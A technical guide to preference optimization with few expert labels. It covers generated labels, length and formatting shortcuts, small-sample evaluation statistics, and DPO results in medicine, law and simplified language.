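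Some of the improvement doesn't depend on seed labels. Kim and colleagues also ran SPA on an instruction-tuned Mistral model without seed labels, using the base model as the reference for labelling, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%. A specialist team could easily mistake such a general improvement for progress towards its expert's standard.

### The effect on answer length

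With 500 seed labels, SPA more than doubled the SFT model's raw win rate but raised the length-controlled rate by only about a third. This gap suggests that the answers became longer and that the judge favored longer answers. In Kim and colleagues' measurements for the 2,000-label seed, the average answer did grow, from 901 characters after SFT to 1,802 after DPO, then to 2,150 and 2,749 after the two SPA rounds.

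A third round raised the raw rate from 19.9% to 21.1% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 16.2% to 15.4%. The two measures differed more on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger starting model, where SPA beat plain DPO by 9.5 points on the raw rate but only 0.9 on the length-controlled rate.

Kim and colleagues subtracted a small penalty per unit of length from each answer's reward before labelling. After two rounds, answers averaged 2,448 characters instead of 2,749, but the length-controlled rate also fell, from 16.2% to 14.5%. A team that wants short clinical notes should therefore check length after every round and not rely on a penalty.

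### Other sources of labels

A separate small model can do the labelling. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, replace the output layer of a model with at most half a billion parameters by one that gives a single score, and train it on the seed with the Bradley-Terry loss. It then labels new pairs for a larger model. Each pair's loss gets the weight

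$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1,$$

where s_w and s_l are the scores of the answers labelled preferred and rejected. A score gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 2 gives 0.76, so near-ties have little influence.

Organizations often have a stock of written answers that nobody has compared. SSPO, a method from Lee, Lim and colleagues, trains on these alongside labelled pairs. It finds the reward threshold that best separates preferred from rejected answers in the labelled pairs, then treats unpaired answers above it as good and those below it as bad. With about 600 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, SSPO beat strong methods trained on about 6,000. Training begins on the labelled pairs alone, but their weight can fall to their share of the data, which is about 3% with 300 pairs and 10,000 unpaired answers.

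Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, score answers by the model's own uncertainty. The model writes five answers to a prompt, each with step-by-step reasoning. The score of an answer is

$$S = \lambda\,\bar H_{\text{top}} - H_{\text{final}},$$

where H̄_top is the average entropy of its most uncertain tokens, H_final is the entropy at the final answer, and λ sets the balance. High scores go to reasoning that passes through uncertain steps and ends in a confident answer. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the rest, in proportion to the difference. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 average 0.6, so the first answer gets a weight of +0.3 and the last −0.2.

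New pairs can consist of embeddings instead of text. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) convert each answer into an embedding, the list of 4,096 numbers in a language model's last layer. Their method, LENS, trains a small network to compress embeddings to 16 numbers and expand them again. Adding a little noise to the compressed version before expanding it produces slightly different embeddings, which keep the label of the original. A reward model then trains on real and synthetic embeddings together. The noise has to be moderate, since gains were much smaller with either a tenth or a hundred times the best variance.

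A strong general model can also judge pairs against written criteria, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. In a specialist field, the expert would write the criteria. This can be an efficient use of their time, because a criterion such as "the answer must name the dangerous combination" makes explicit a rule that would otherwise have to be inferred from dozens of comparisons.

Finally, a team can borrow preferences collected from other people for other tasks. PairRM, a public reward model, was trained on about 500,000 pairs covering summaries, web-assisted answers and general chat. Kim and colleagues used it as an alternative labeller in their loop.

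### Comparing the results

The measures in this table differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

| Source of labels | Seed | Measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's implicit reward (SPA) | About 500 pairs | Length-controlled win rate | 7.9% (DPO on the seed) | 10.4% |
| Small model, weighted by confidence | About 21,000 pairs | Answers scored above the SFT model's | 72.7% (DPO on all 71,000 human labels) | 75.2% |
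| Entropy scores (GEM), general | 500 pairs | Accuracy at picking the preferred answer | 58.5% (next-best method) | 63.0% |
| Entropy scores (GEM), medical | 3,000 pairs | Accuracy at picking the preferred answer | 70.1% (DPO) | 78.2% |
| Synthetic embeddings (LENS) | 100 pairs | Reward of the best of 16 answers | 0.68 (seed only) | 0.93 |
| Synthetic embeddings (LENS) | 1,000 pairs | Reward of the best of 16 answers | 1.43 (seed only) | 2.20 |
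| GPT-4 scoring by criteria | None; about 60,000 AI labels | Length-controlled win rate | 7.6% (SFT model) | 11.8% |
| Borrowed reward model (PairRM) | 2,000 pairs, plus 500,000 borrowed | Length-controlled win rate | 9.0% (DPO on the seed) | 11.9% |

The small labeller needs far more data than a specialist team has. When Afzali and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on about 7,000 pairs covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, it agreed with human labels only 56.7% of the time. With a few hundred pairs, its agreement would probably be close to chance. Each of their main results comes from a single run.

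Tests by Afzali and colleagues raise a doubt about SPA's labels. Models with a scoring layer agreed with people on 63% to 69% of pairs, compared with 51% to 57% for models trained with DPO. But they describe the DPO models' choices in this test as comparisons of raw likelihood, which also worked badly for Kim and colleagues. Tao and colleagues similarly found that reward models trained on likelihood-based labels scored lower than those trained on the seed alone.

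GEM's medical result is the closest to a specialist's situation, but Zhao and colleagues say the labels came from "experts or heuristic signals", so they may not all reflect clinical judgement. The entropy score also uses none of the expert's preferences, which enter mainly through initial SFT on the preferred answers. It can therefore reward a model for being confident about a wrong dose.

The evidence at 100 labels is strongest for LENS, but it produces a reward model, not a trained policy or text pairs. A team would have to use that model to choose among sampled answers or to label pairs for DPO. Real labels also helped more than synthetic ones. A reward model trained on 1,000 real pairs scored 1.43, while LENS reached 0.93 from 100.

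PairRM's training data included UltraFeedback, an advantage that a specialist team's borrowed model wouldn't have. SPA still did better with labels from the policy itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on.

Afzali and colleagues saw a severe case of this when their small labeller labelled fresh answers from a 3-billion-parameter policy during training. The policy's answers beat the SFT model's 55.1% of the time, compared with 85.3% when a dedicated reward model did the labelling. The expert should therefore label answers from the same model whose answers the labeller will later label.

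### How many generated labels replace an expert's

Generated labels are usually less accurate than an expert's, but there can be many more of them. If errors are independent, a label that is right with probability q carries 1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). If the expert is right 80% of the time, 300 expert labels carry about 83 bits.

| Accuracy of generated labels | Bits per label | Labels needed to match 300 from the expert |
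|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.189 | 440 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 700 |
| 65% | 0.066 | 1,270 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 2,870 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 11,500 |

Improving label accuracy from 55% to 65% is thus worth as much as labelling nine times as many pairs. Filtering out less confident labels can help for the same reason. If a program is right on 75% of its most confident third and on 55% of the rest, 3,000 labels contain about 203 bits of information, and 189 of those bits come from the 1,000 most confident labels.

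*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* gives some evidence for filtering by the size of the score gap. An AI judge scored its training pairs. Models trained on 5,000 pairs with gaps of at least 3 points met 83.2% of the constraints in one benchmark, compared with 80.9% for models trained on 5,000 pairs with gaps of 1 point.

The table doesn't apply to labels from a model that learned only from the 300 seed labels, because their errors share a cause. Even ten thousand such labels can't contain more information about the expert than the original 300. The table also doesn't apply to labels from a general judge that consistently uses the wrong standard for certain questions.

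Suppose a judge is right on 90% of ordinary questions but only 30% of specialist ones, where it usually picks the reassuring answer over the correct one. If a fifth of the questions are specialist, its overall accuracy is 78%, almost the same as the expert's. At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same weight in the gradient, so the direction of learning on each type of question depends on whether right labels outnumber wrong ones.

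| Labels | Ordinary questions | Specialist questions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from the expert | +144 | +36 |
| 3,000 from the judge | +1,920 | −240 |
| Both, with equal weight | +2,064 | −204 |
| Both, with the judge's labels at one-tenth weight | +336 | +12 |

With equal weights, the policy learns the wrong standard on the very questions the team hired an expert for. The expert would prevail on those questions only if the judge's weight stayed below 0.15. Using the judge only for ordinary questions would be better still. Weighting by the judge's confidence wouldn't fix this if the judge is confidently wrong.

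### How errors in the seed grow

Self-labelling can make a rule the policy learned by accident stronger than the one the expert meant to teach. Suppose the pharmacist's 300 pairs have trained a policy to name dangerous drug combinations and also to write at length. If the policy now names the combination in 90% of its answers, and the two answers to a prompt are independent, both will name it in 81% of new pairs and neither will in 1%. Of 10,000 new pairs, only 1,800 will contrast an answer that names the combination with one that doesn't. The labels for the other 8,200 will depend on some other difference, often length.

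The next policy then prefers longer answers more strongly and labels the following round accordingly. The growth in answer length under SPA is consistent with this account, although Kim and colleagues didn't test it directly. Keeping only pairs that differ on the point that matters would interrupt the cycle and remove the pairs of similar responses that are most likely to cause likelihood displacement.

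Chance differences between seed sets can also grow. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with three random seed sets of 2,000 pairs, and the length-controlled win rates differed by 0.8 points after plain DPO and by 2.6 points after SPA.

A labeller trained on an uneven seed set favours the goal that the seed covers more. Afzali and colleagues trained labellers on different mixtures of harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, then used them to label the same balanced set. Compared with an even mixture, a seed with 80% harmlessness pairs led to a final model that scored 3.1 points lower on helpfulness, and a seed with 80% helpfulness pairs led to one that scored 4.4 points lower on harmlessness. Preferences borrowed from other users bring the same risk, since people who agree on the facts may still differ on how cautious an answer should be.

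Deliberately corrupted labels did similar damage. Afzali and colleagues took a helpfulness seed set and added pairs with the harmful answer labeled as preferred. As these pairs rose from 5% to 20% of the seed set, the final model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%.

### New prompts instead of more rejected answers

The simplest way to enlarge a set is to sample more answers to its existing prompts, but this rarely helps. It may have contributed to the collapse that Feng and Yang saw with 325 pairs. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the much larger Ling language models, repeating prompts with varied responses slightly lowered DPO performance.

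Extra samples are more useful for finding a better preferred answer than for finding a rejected one, because Pan and colleagues identify the preferred answer's quality as the main influence on DPO's results. The rejected answer can still matter when there are many candidates. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends choosing a rejected answer whose reward is about two standard deviations below the average for its prompt. If rewards follow a bell curve, only about one answer in 44 scores that low, and finding it requires a strong reward model, which a specialist team rarely has.

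Generated labels are therefore best used on new prompts from the expert's field. SPA does this with a new batch of prompts in every round.

### Checking the labeller first

The team can check whether a program's labels are good enough to use by comparing them with the seed labels. A judge that hasn't trained on the seed can label all 300 pairs. For a labeller that learns from the seed, the team can split the pairs into five groups of 60, train on four groups and label the fifth, then repeat until every pair has a label from a model that never trained on it. The pairs reserved for the final test should stay out of this check.

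Agreement with the expert understates a program's accuracy, because the expert also makes mistakes. If the expert is right with probability e and the errors are independent, an agreement rate of a implies an accuracy of

$$q = \frac{a-(1-e)}{2e-1}.$$

If e is 80%, agreement of 62% implies an accuracy of 70%. With 300 pairs, the standard error is about 3 points for the agreement rate and almost 5 points for the accuracy. The team should also measure agreement separately on the questions that need specialist knowledge, even if there are only a few dozen. Agreement below 50% on those questions is a reason to leave them to the expert.

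If the labels pass, one round with a few thousand new prompts is a reasonable trial. The team should measure KL against the original SFT model, because SPA replaces its reference model every round and small shifts can add up to a large one. The expert can then compare the new model with the best model trained on the seed alone, using checkpoints with similar answer lengths. If the expert has no clear preference, the generated labels aren't worth keeping.

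## Testing whether the training worked

A test of 30 comparisons can miss a large difference between two models, so an expert's lack of a clear preference doesn't mean the models are equally good. A test this small can also make a useless change look like a success.

### How little a small test settles

The standard error of a share p measured on n comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. If two models are equally good, the expert should prefer each one half the time, so with 60 comparisons about 95% of results would fall between 37% and 63%. A model that guesses on 60 held-out pairs would have the same range of accuracy, so 60% accuracy on such a set is weak evidence of learning.

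A team can also work out in advance how many comparisons it needs. For an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a true win rate that differs from 50% by δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}.$$

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Expert time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 65 hours |
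| 60% | 200 | 16 hours |
| 65% | 90 | 7 hours |
| 70% | 50 | 4 hours |

With 60 comparisons, the test reaches 80% power only for win rates of 68% or more. It would miss a true win rate of 60% about two-thirds of the time.

These error bars are slightly too narrow for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If an expert finds no dangerous errors in 30 answers, it gives an error rate of 0% ± 0. The Wilson interval, one of two alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 11%.

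The other recommended method is a Bayesian calculation that treats all win rates as equally likely before the test. Suppose the new model wins 36 of 60 comparisons. The Wilson interval runs from 47% to 71%, so the result isn't statistically significant, but the Bayesian calculation gives a 94% chance that the true win rate is above 50%. A team choosing between two otherwise similar models can reasonably act on that.

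A test can't show whether the training worked if it was also used to pick the best of several checkpoints. Suppose three checkpoints are all as good as the starting model, and the expert compares each one with that model on a separate set of 60 prompts. The highest-scoring one will win about 55% of its comparisons on average, so the chosen checkpoint needs a second test on new prompts.

### Getting more from the same labels

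Holding out 60 of 300 pairs removes a fifth of the training data and gives an estimate with a 13-point margin of error. Cross-validation, the five-group rotation already suggested for checking a program's labels, uses all 300 pairs for the estimate and narrows the margin to about 6 points. The real margin is a little wider because the five models share most of their training data. The final model can then train on all 300 pairs. If the team used these results to choose its settings, it still needs a separate test set.

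All pairs from one prompt should go into the same set, either training or test. Feng and Yang's larger sonnet set has five pairs per prompt, all with the same preferred answer. If a random fifth of those pairs were held out, over 99% of the test pairs would share their preferred answer with a training pair, and a model could score well by memorizing. Near-copies of a prompt, such as two that describe the same patient with different ages, carry the same risk.

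Related test questions also provide less information than independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that correcting for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. In the worst case, 60 pairs from 12 prompts provide no more information than 12 independent pairs, which gives a margin of error of 28 points. Using one pair per prompt in the test set avoids the problem.

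Results also vary with the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training pairs. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two KTO runs with the same data and starting model got 35.0% and 41.5% on the same 200 questions. Their overall scores were closer, at 47.8% and 50.3%, so an average can hide large differences on one type of question. However, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed.

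The best way to report results from several seeds is to compute the gain within each seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does this for models trained to explain internal representations in words. Across five seeds, DPO raised one score by an average of 0.089 over SFT, and the gains had a standard deviation of only 0.010. With three seeds per method, the evidence is modest even if all three scores of the first method beat all three of the second, because this happens one time in 20 when the methods are equally good. Extra seeds can't make up for a test with too few prompts.

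### Ranking, writing and general ability

Three common measures can give different verdicts on the same model.

| Measure | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | Whether the model ranks the preferred answer first in held-out pairs | The quality of the answers it now writes |
| Win rate | Whether a judge prefers its new answers to another model's | Damage on other kinds of task |
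| Standard benchmarks | Whether it has kept its general ability | Whether it meets the expert's standard |

Ranking accuracy has more than one definition, and scores from different definitions are not comparable. The usual one compares the implicit rewards of the two answers, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half correct. Chen and colleagues compare the policy's raw probabilities instead. By that measure, Zephyr ranked 42% of pairs correctly on one public dataset. Dividing each log probability by the answer's length raised this to 54%.

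Even good DPO models can be mediocre at ranking responses. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model ranked 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 70% for a dedicated reward model of similar size.

A model that ranks responses accurately may still write poorly. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports running DPO on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the win rate began to drop while the loss on held-out pairs was still falling, so the usual signs of overfitting hadn't appeared when the decline began.

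The two measures can diverge because ranking only compares existing answers, but the model can write others. In the earlier example with three possible replies, the displaced model correctly ranks "No" above "Never" but replies "Yes" two-thirds of the time. He et al. add that as training changes the policy, the labelled answers become less representative of what the model writes.

When He and colleagues varied the amount of training data, ranking accuracy levelled off at about half of the dataset, but the win rate kept improving. A flat accuracy curve is therefore not a reason to stop collecting labels.

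Benchmarks are a useful check on the win rate, since Oh and colleagues saw it rise while benchmark scores collapsed. They need no expert time and often have a thousand or more questions. Comparing the two models question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. If both models score about 70% on 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 percentage points when the team treats the two scores as independent. It falls to 0.9 points if the models' results on each question have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for a model and a lightly trained copy of it.

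A team with few labels can estimate ranking accuracy by cross-validation and should use new expert judgements to measure the win rate. Judging an answer to a new prompt is more useful than judging a second answer to the same prompt. Extra answers per prompt help mainly when grading is automatic. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, grading ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

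### Features that give the label away

A careful split doesn't protect against shortcuts, because the held-out pairs contain them too. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well a single feature predicts the label. Let p_w and p_l be the shares of preferred and rejected answers that have the feature. If the two answers are independent and a coin toss settles ties, the accuracy is

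$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_w - p_l|.$$

If 90% of the pharmacist's preferred answers and 50% of the rejected ones tell the patient to call a doctor, then knowing only which answers include that advice is enough to predict 70% of the labels.

Length is the first feature to check. The team should score the held-out pairs by always choosing the longer answer and compare the accuracy with the model's. It should then look separately at the pairs where the expert preferred the shorter answer. The numbers below are invented.

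| Held-out pairs | Number | Ranked correctly by length | Ranked correctly by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is longer | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Preferred answer is shorter | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 60 | 40 (67%) | 42 (70%) |

The model has mostly learned to prefer longer answers. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but it gets only a quarter of the pairs right when the preferred answer is the shorter one. With 20 such pairs, the margin of error is about 20 points, so it is better to run this check on the cross-validation results, which would include about 100 of them.

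A few hundred pairs may not be enough to separate length from quality. Suppose the better answer is longer in 90% of pairs and the expert mislabels 10% at random. The preferred answer will be longer in 82% of pairs. Of 300 pairs, only 54 contradict the rule "pick the longer answer", and half of those are labelling errors. A model that learned the length rule would fit the data almost as well as one that learned what the expert meant.

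When different models write the preferred and rejected answers, formatting alone can reveal which is which. Curci and colleagues built pairs in which one model wrote every preferred answer and a smaller model wrote every rejected one. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart using only formatting, such as bold text and heading marks. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random preferred answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. In one of these two cases, the preferred and rejected answers barely differed in length, so a length test alone would have missed the formatting shortcut.

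DPO models trained on single-source pairs ranked their training pairs about 27% more accurately than models trained on answers from many sources, but did worse on benchmarks. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the varied data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-source pairs lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. A team that pairs an expert's own text with a model's draft takes the same risk, because style can reveal which answer is preferred. Having one model write both answers removes that clue, although the expert may still favour a certain style.

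Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show for a simplified class of policies that even with unlimited data, DPO relies on irrelevant features when they are more common in preferred answers or correlate with a feature that matters. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that the model learns a difference in a feature's average between preferred and rejected answers from the first training step.

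Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers. If a tie counts as half a vote for each answer, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so the model learns to ignore whatever differs between the two. For example, an expert could approve both a long and a short version of the same advice.

Labelling errors that follow a shortcut, such as length, also do more harm than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested both kinds on a 2.8-billion-parameter model whose accuracy was 63.3% with the original labels. At the lowest error rate tested, accuracy fell to 62.3% with random errors and to 51.7% with errors tied to length.

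### Length and AI judges

A model can pass a length check on held-out pairs while its own answers keep getting longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained models on two public datasets whose preferred answers were only 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones on average. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the model had written. The team should therefore also measure the length of the answers the trained model writes.

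Park and colleagues correct for length inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where |y| is an answer's length in tokens. With α = 0.01, a preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a gradient factor of 0.38 instead of 0.50, and one that is 50 tokens shorter starts with 0.62. Pairs that go against the length rule therefore have more influence. Among models with the same average answer length, this raised win rates by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

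Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the correction didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two ways of removing length bias from reward models both lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer. A specialist may have good reasons to prefer detail, so the team should ask before penalizing it.

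AI judges often prefer long answers too. Park and colleagues cite a study of 13-billion-parameter models in which the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on pairs labelled by the size of the model that wrote each answer. If the same kind of judge labels the training pairs and scores the test, longer answers can look better at both stages. *UNMASK* (2026) also found length and formatting shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models.

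Even unbiased errors make a judge less useful. If a judge picks the worse answer 30% of the time at random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 54%, and distinguishing it from 50% takes about 1,200 comparisons instead of 200. An AI judge can make that many cheaply, but more comparisons can't remove a bias. So when the team checks a judge against the expert's labels, it should show each pair in both orders and see whether agreement falls when the expert preferred the shorter answer.

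### Warning signs

Several problems show up in the training logs or in a few dozen new answers. In TRL, the relevant log entries are "rewards/accuracies", "rewards/margins" and "logps/chosen", according to Mintlify.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy near 100%, held-out accuracy much lower | The model has memorized the pairs | Use an earlier checkpoint or add new prompts |
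| Training and held-out accuracy both near 100% | A shortcut or near-copies in the test set, since noisy labels should keep accuracy lower | Test length, formatting and source alone; split again by prompt |
| Margins still growing, new answers no better | Overoptimization, which DPO's lack of a finite target allows | Stop earlier, or use IPO or label smoothing |
| Log probabilities of preferred answers falling | Likelihood displacement, often from pairs of similar answers | Read new samples; if they are worse, remove similar pairs or add an SFT term |
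| Answers much longer than before | A length shortcut in the pairs or a judge that favours length | Add pairs in which the shorter answer is better, or correct for length in the loss |
| Repetitive or nearly empty answers | The policy has moved too far from the reference model | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate |
| Large differences between seeds | Unstable training, or too few pairs to settle what the model should learn | Lower the learning rate and add varied pairs; don't just keep the best seed |
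| Win rate rising, benchmark scores falling | Damage to general ability | Choose a checkpoint with a lower KL divergence |

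## Use in specialist domains where experts do the labelling

Few published experiments in medicine, law and education resemble a project with 300 expert comparisons. Most use more than a thousand pairs, and in many the experts only checked cases or tested the finished model. These experiments still show which problems come up when the subject is specialized and labels are scarce.

### Results in medicine, law and simplified language

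Four studies come closest to this setting, and all applied DPO to an SFT model. Savage, Ma and colleagues trained models to sort clinical cases and patient messages (*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, 2025). Gao, Johnson and colleagues simplified German news sentences for people with intellectual disabilities (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Liu, Long and colleagues trained a model to diagnose infertility and plan its treatment (*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, 2026). Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson summarized court rulings in Icelandic, which has little training data (*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, 2025).

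| Task and measure | Training pairs | Source of the labels | Model | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing urinary infections (F1 score) | 300 | Three physicians, correcting cases written by GPT-4 | Llama 3, 8B | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Choosing who should answer a message (F1 score) | 1,300 | One physician | Llama 3, 8B | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Judging how urgent a message is (F1 score) | 1,300 | The same physician | Llama 3, 8B | 0.79 | 0.91 |
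| Simplifying German (held-out pairs ranked correctly) | About 2,400 | Four simplification experts | Three models, 7B to 8B | 50% (chance) | 61% |
| Simplifying German (held-out pairs ranked correctly) | About 2,400 | People with intellectual disabilities | The same three | 50% (chance) | 44% to 52% |
| Naming at least one correct infertility diagnosis | About 1,500 | Patient records, with 50 cases picked by hand | OpenBioLLM, 8B | 87% | 41% |
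| Legal accuracy of Icelandic summaries (1 to 5) | Up to 2,600 | No expert choices | GPT-SW3, 1.3B | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Legal accuracy of Icelandic summaries (1 to 5) | Up to 2,600 | No expert choices | Llama 2, 7B | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it. Only the urinary infection set has a few hundred examples. Its rule was explicit (white blood cells in the urine plus urinary symptoms), and SFT had already raised the score from 0.63 to 0.98, which left DPO little room for improvement.

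DPO helped more with the patient messages, where the criteria were harder to write down. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 0.52 to 0.66 at choosing who should reply, but fell from 0.87 to 0.85 on urgency. Each question had only two possible answers, so the preferred answer determined the rejected one. DPO therefore had no information that SFT lacked, and any gain came from how it used the labels. The scores would probably be lower in a working clinic, because Savage and colleagues left out ambiguous messages. One physician labelled both the training and test messages, so the scores measure agreement with that person.

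In the German experiment, the models' output became easier to read but less faithful to the intended meaning. For one model trained on the experts' labels, the score for similarity in meaning to professional simplifications fell from 0.90 to 0.78. The way Gao and colleagues collected the labels may partly explain this. Two of the four experts, and all the labellers with intellectual disabilities, chose between two simplified sentences without seeing the original, so they could not tell when a sentence had lost part of its meaning.

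After one pass of DPO, the infertility model's written diagnoses collapsed, although its average accuracy on three structured decisions barely changed, from 76.7% to 76.0%. Liu and colleagues had selected pairs mainly for errors in two treatment decisions, and the worst damage was to the diagnosis, which the selection ignored. In about 300 of the samples, the SFT model's treatment decisions were already correct. Pairs whose two responses agree on the main point can cause likelihood displacement, though nobody tested whether that happened here. With longer training, accuracy at choosing the type of treatment fell from 75% after one pass (about 190 updates) to 12% in a run of two passes.

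Choosing pairs and checkpoints by an automatic score is risky, as the small Icelandic model shows. Harðarson and colleagues generated the comparison set with the model that scored best on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human summaries, and also used ROUGE to decide how long to train. The small DPO model got the highest ROUGE score of all, but a lawyer who ranked five models on 25 rulings put it last. Its summaries sometimes earned full marks for legal accuracy but often earned 1 or 2, which Harðarson and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

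Work on tutoring relies even more on generated pairs. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses about 29,000 synthetic pairs. In a sample read by hand, many rejected answers meant to be less clear were just paraphrases of the preferred ones. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) scores candidate replies automatically and discards pairs with nearly equal scores. For African languages with little data, *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) takes every preferred answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro and every rejected one from small Llama and Gemma models. A model trained on these pairs could learn to recognize Gemini's style instead of good teaching.

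### What else 50 expert hours could buy

At ten minutes each, 300 comparisons take 50 expert hours, but the time per comparison depends heavily on the length of the answers. Gao and colleagues' experts judged about 180 pairs of short texts an hour, and at that rate 50 hours would cover about 9,000 pairs. Ten minutes is more realistic for long clinical or legal answers. The other times in this table are rough assumptions.

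| Use of the time | Expert time | What 50 hours buys |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 10 minutes each | 300 pairs |
| Example answers for SFT | 30 minutes each | 100 answers |
| Corrections to the model's drafts | 20 minutes each | 150 corrected answers, each of which also forms a pair with its draft |
| A written rubric for an AI judge | 10 hours, plus 10 minutes per check | One rubric and 240 comparisons to check the judge against |
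| Worked examples in the prompt | 1 hour each | Six examples, with time left for 264 comparisons |

At this pace, testing would take another 15 hours of expert time, because detecting a true win rate of 65% requires about 90 comparisons.

Example answers are more useful than comparisons when the model lacks knowledge or doesn't know the format. The urinary infection result suggests that a few hundred examples can be enough to teach a clear rule. *MedLLM* (2026) reports that DPO on a medical model with about 0.1 billion parameters sharply widened the margin between right and wrong answers but barely changed accuracy, so comparisons were a poor way to add medical knowledge.

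*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) supports using comparisons to build a legal judge. It trains judge models on 2,540 pairs, once with DPO and once with SFT on the preferred answers alone. On two test sets, DPO raised accuracy at picking the better of two answers by 15.9 and 35.3 percentage points, and SFT raised it by 3.5 and 1.9. DPO trains models directly for this task, so the result is weak evidence about which method produces a model that writes better legal answers.

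**Corrections** give the team both an expert answer and a comparison. The draft and the corrected version contain the same tokens up to the first change, so those tokens cancel in the DPO margin and only the text from the edit onwards affects it. However, using DPO on such similar versions risks likelihood displacement, which SFT on the corrected versions avoids. The evidence for corrections shows mainly that experts can work this way. In Savage and colleagues' study, three physicians edited 800 cases drafted by GPT-4. In Liu and colleagues' study, two fertility specialists edited the reasoning that a model had drafted for the reference answers. Neither study compared editing with labelling pairs.

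A rubric can separate qualities that a single choice mixes together. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) checks 26,804 blinded comparisons by clinicians against separate ratings of accuracy and harmlessness, and finds that preference is a poor proxy for safety. An expert can prefer the clearer of two answers even if it contains a dangerous dose. Asking about harm separately in each comparison takes little extra time and lets the team remove pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe.

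Rubrics can also take a lot of expert time. *ClinAlign* (2026) describes rubrics for 7,034 medical prompts, each accepted only when two physicians approved it. If each physician spent ten minutes per rubric, one round of checks would take more than 2,300 physician hours. A small team can instead write one rubric for its whole field, with a few additions for difficult types of question. It can then use expert comparisons where the judge's confidence is low, as in *MentalHospital* (2026), where clinicians compared candidate assessments of psychiatric encounters only in such cases. Experts should still check some randomly chosen cases, since a judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

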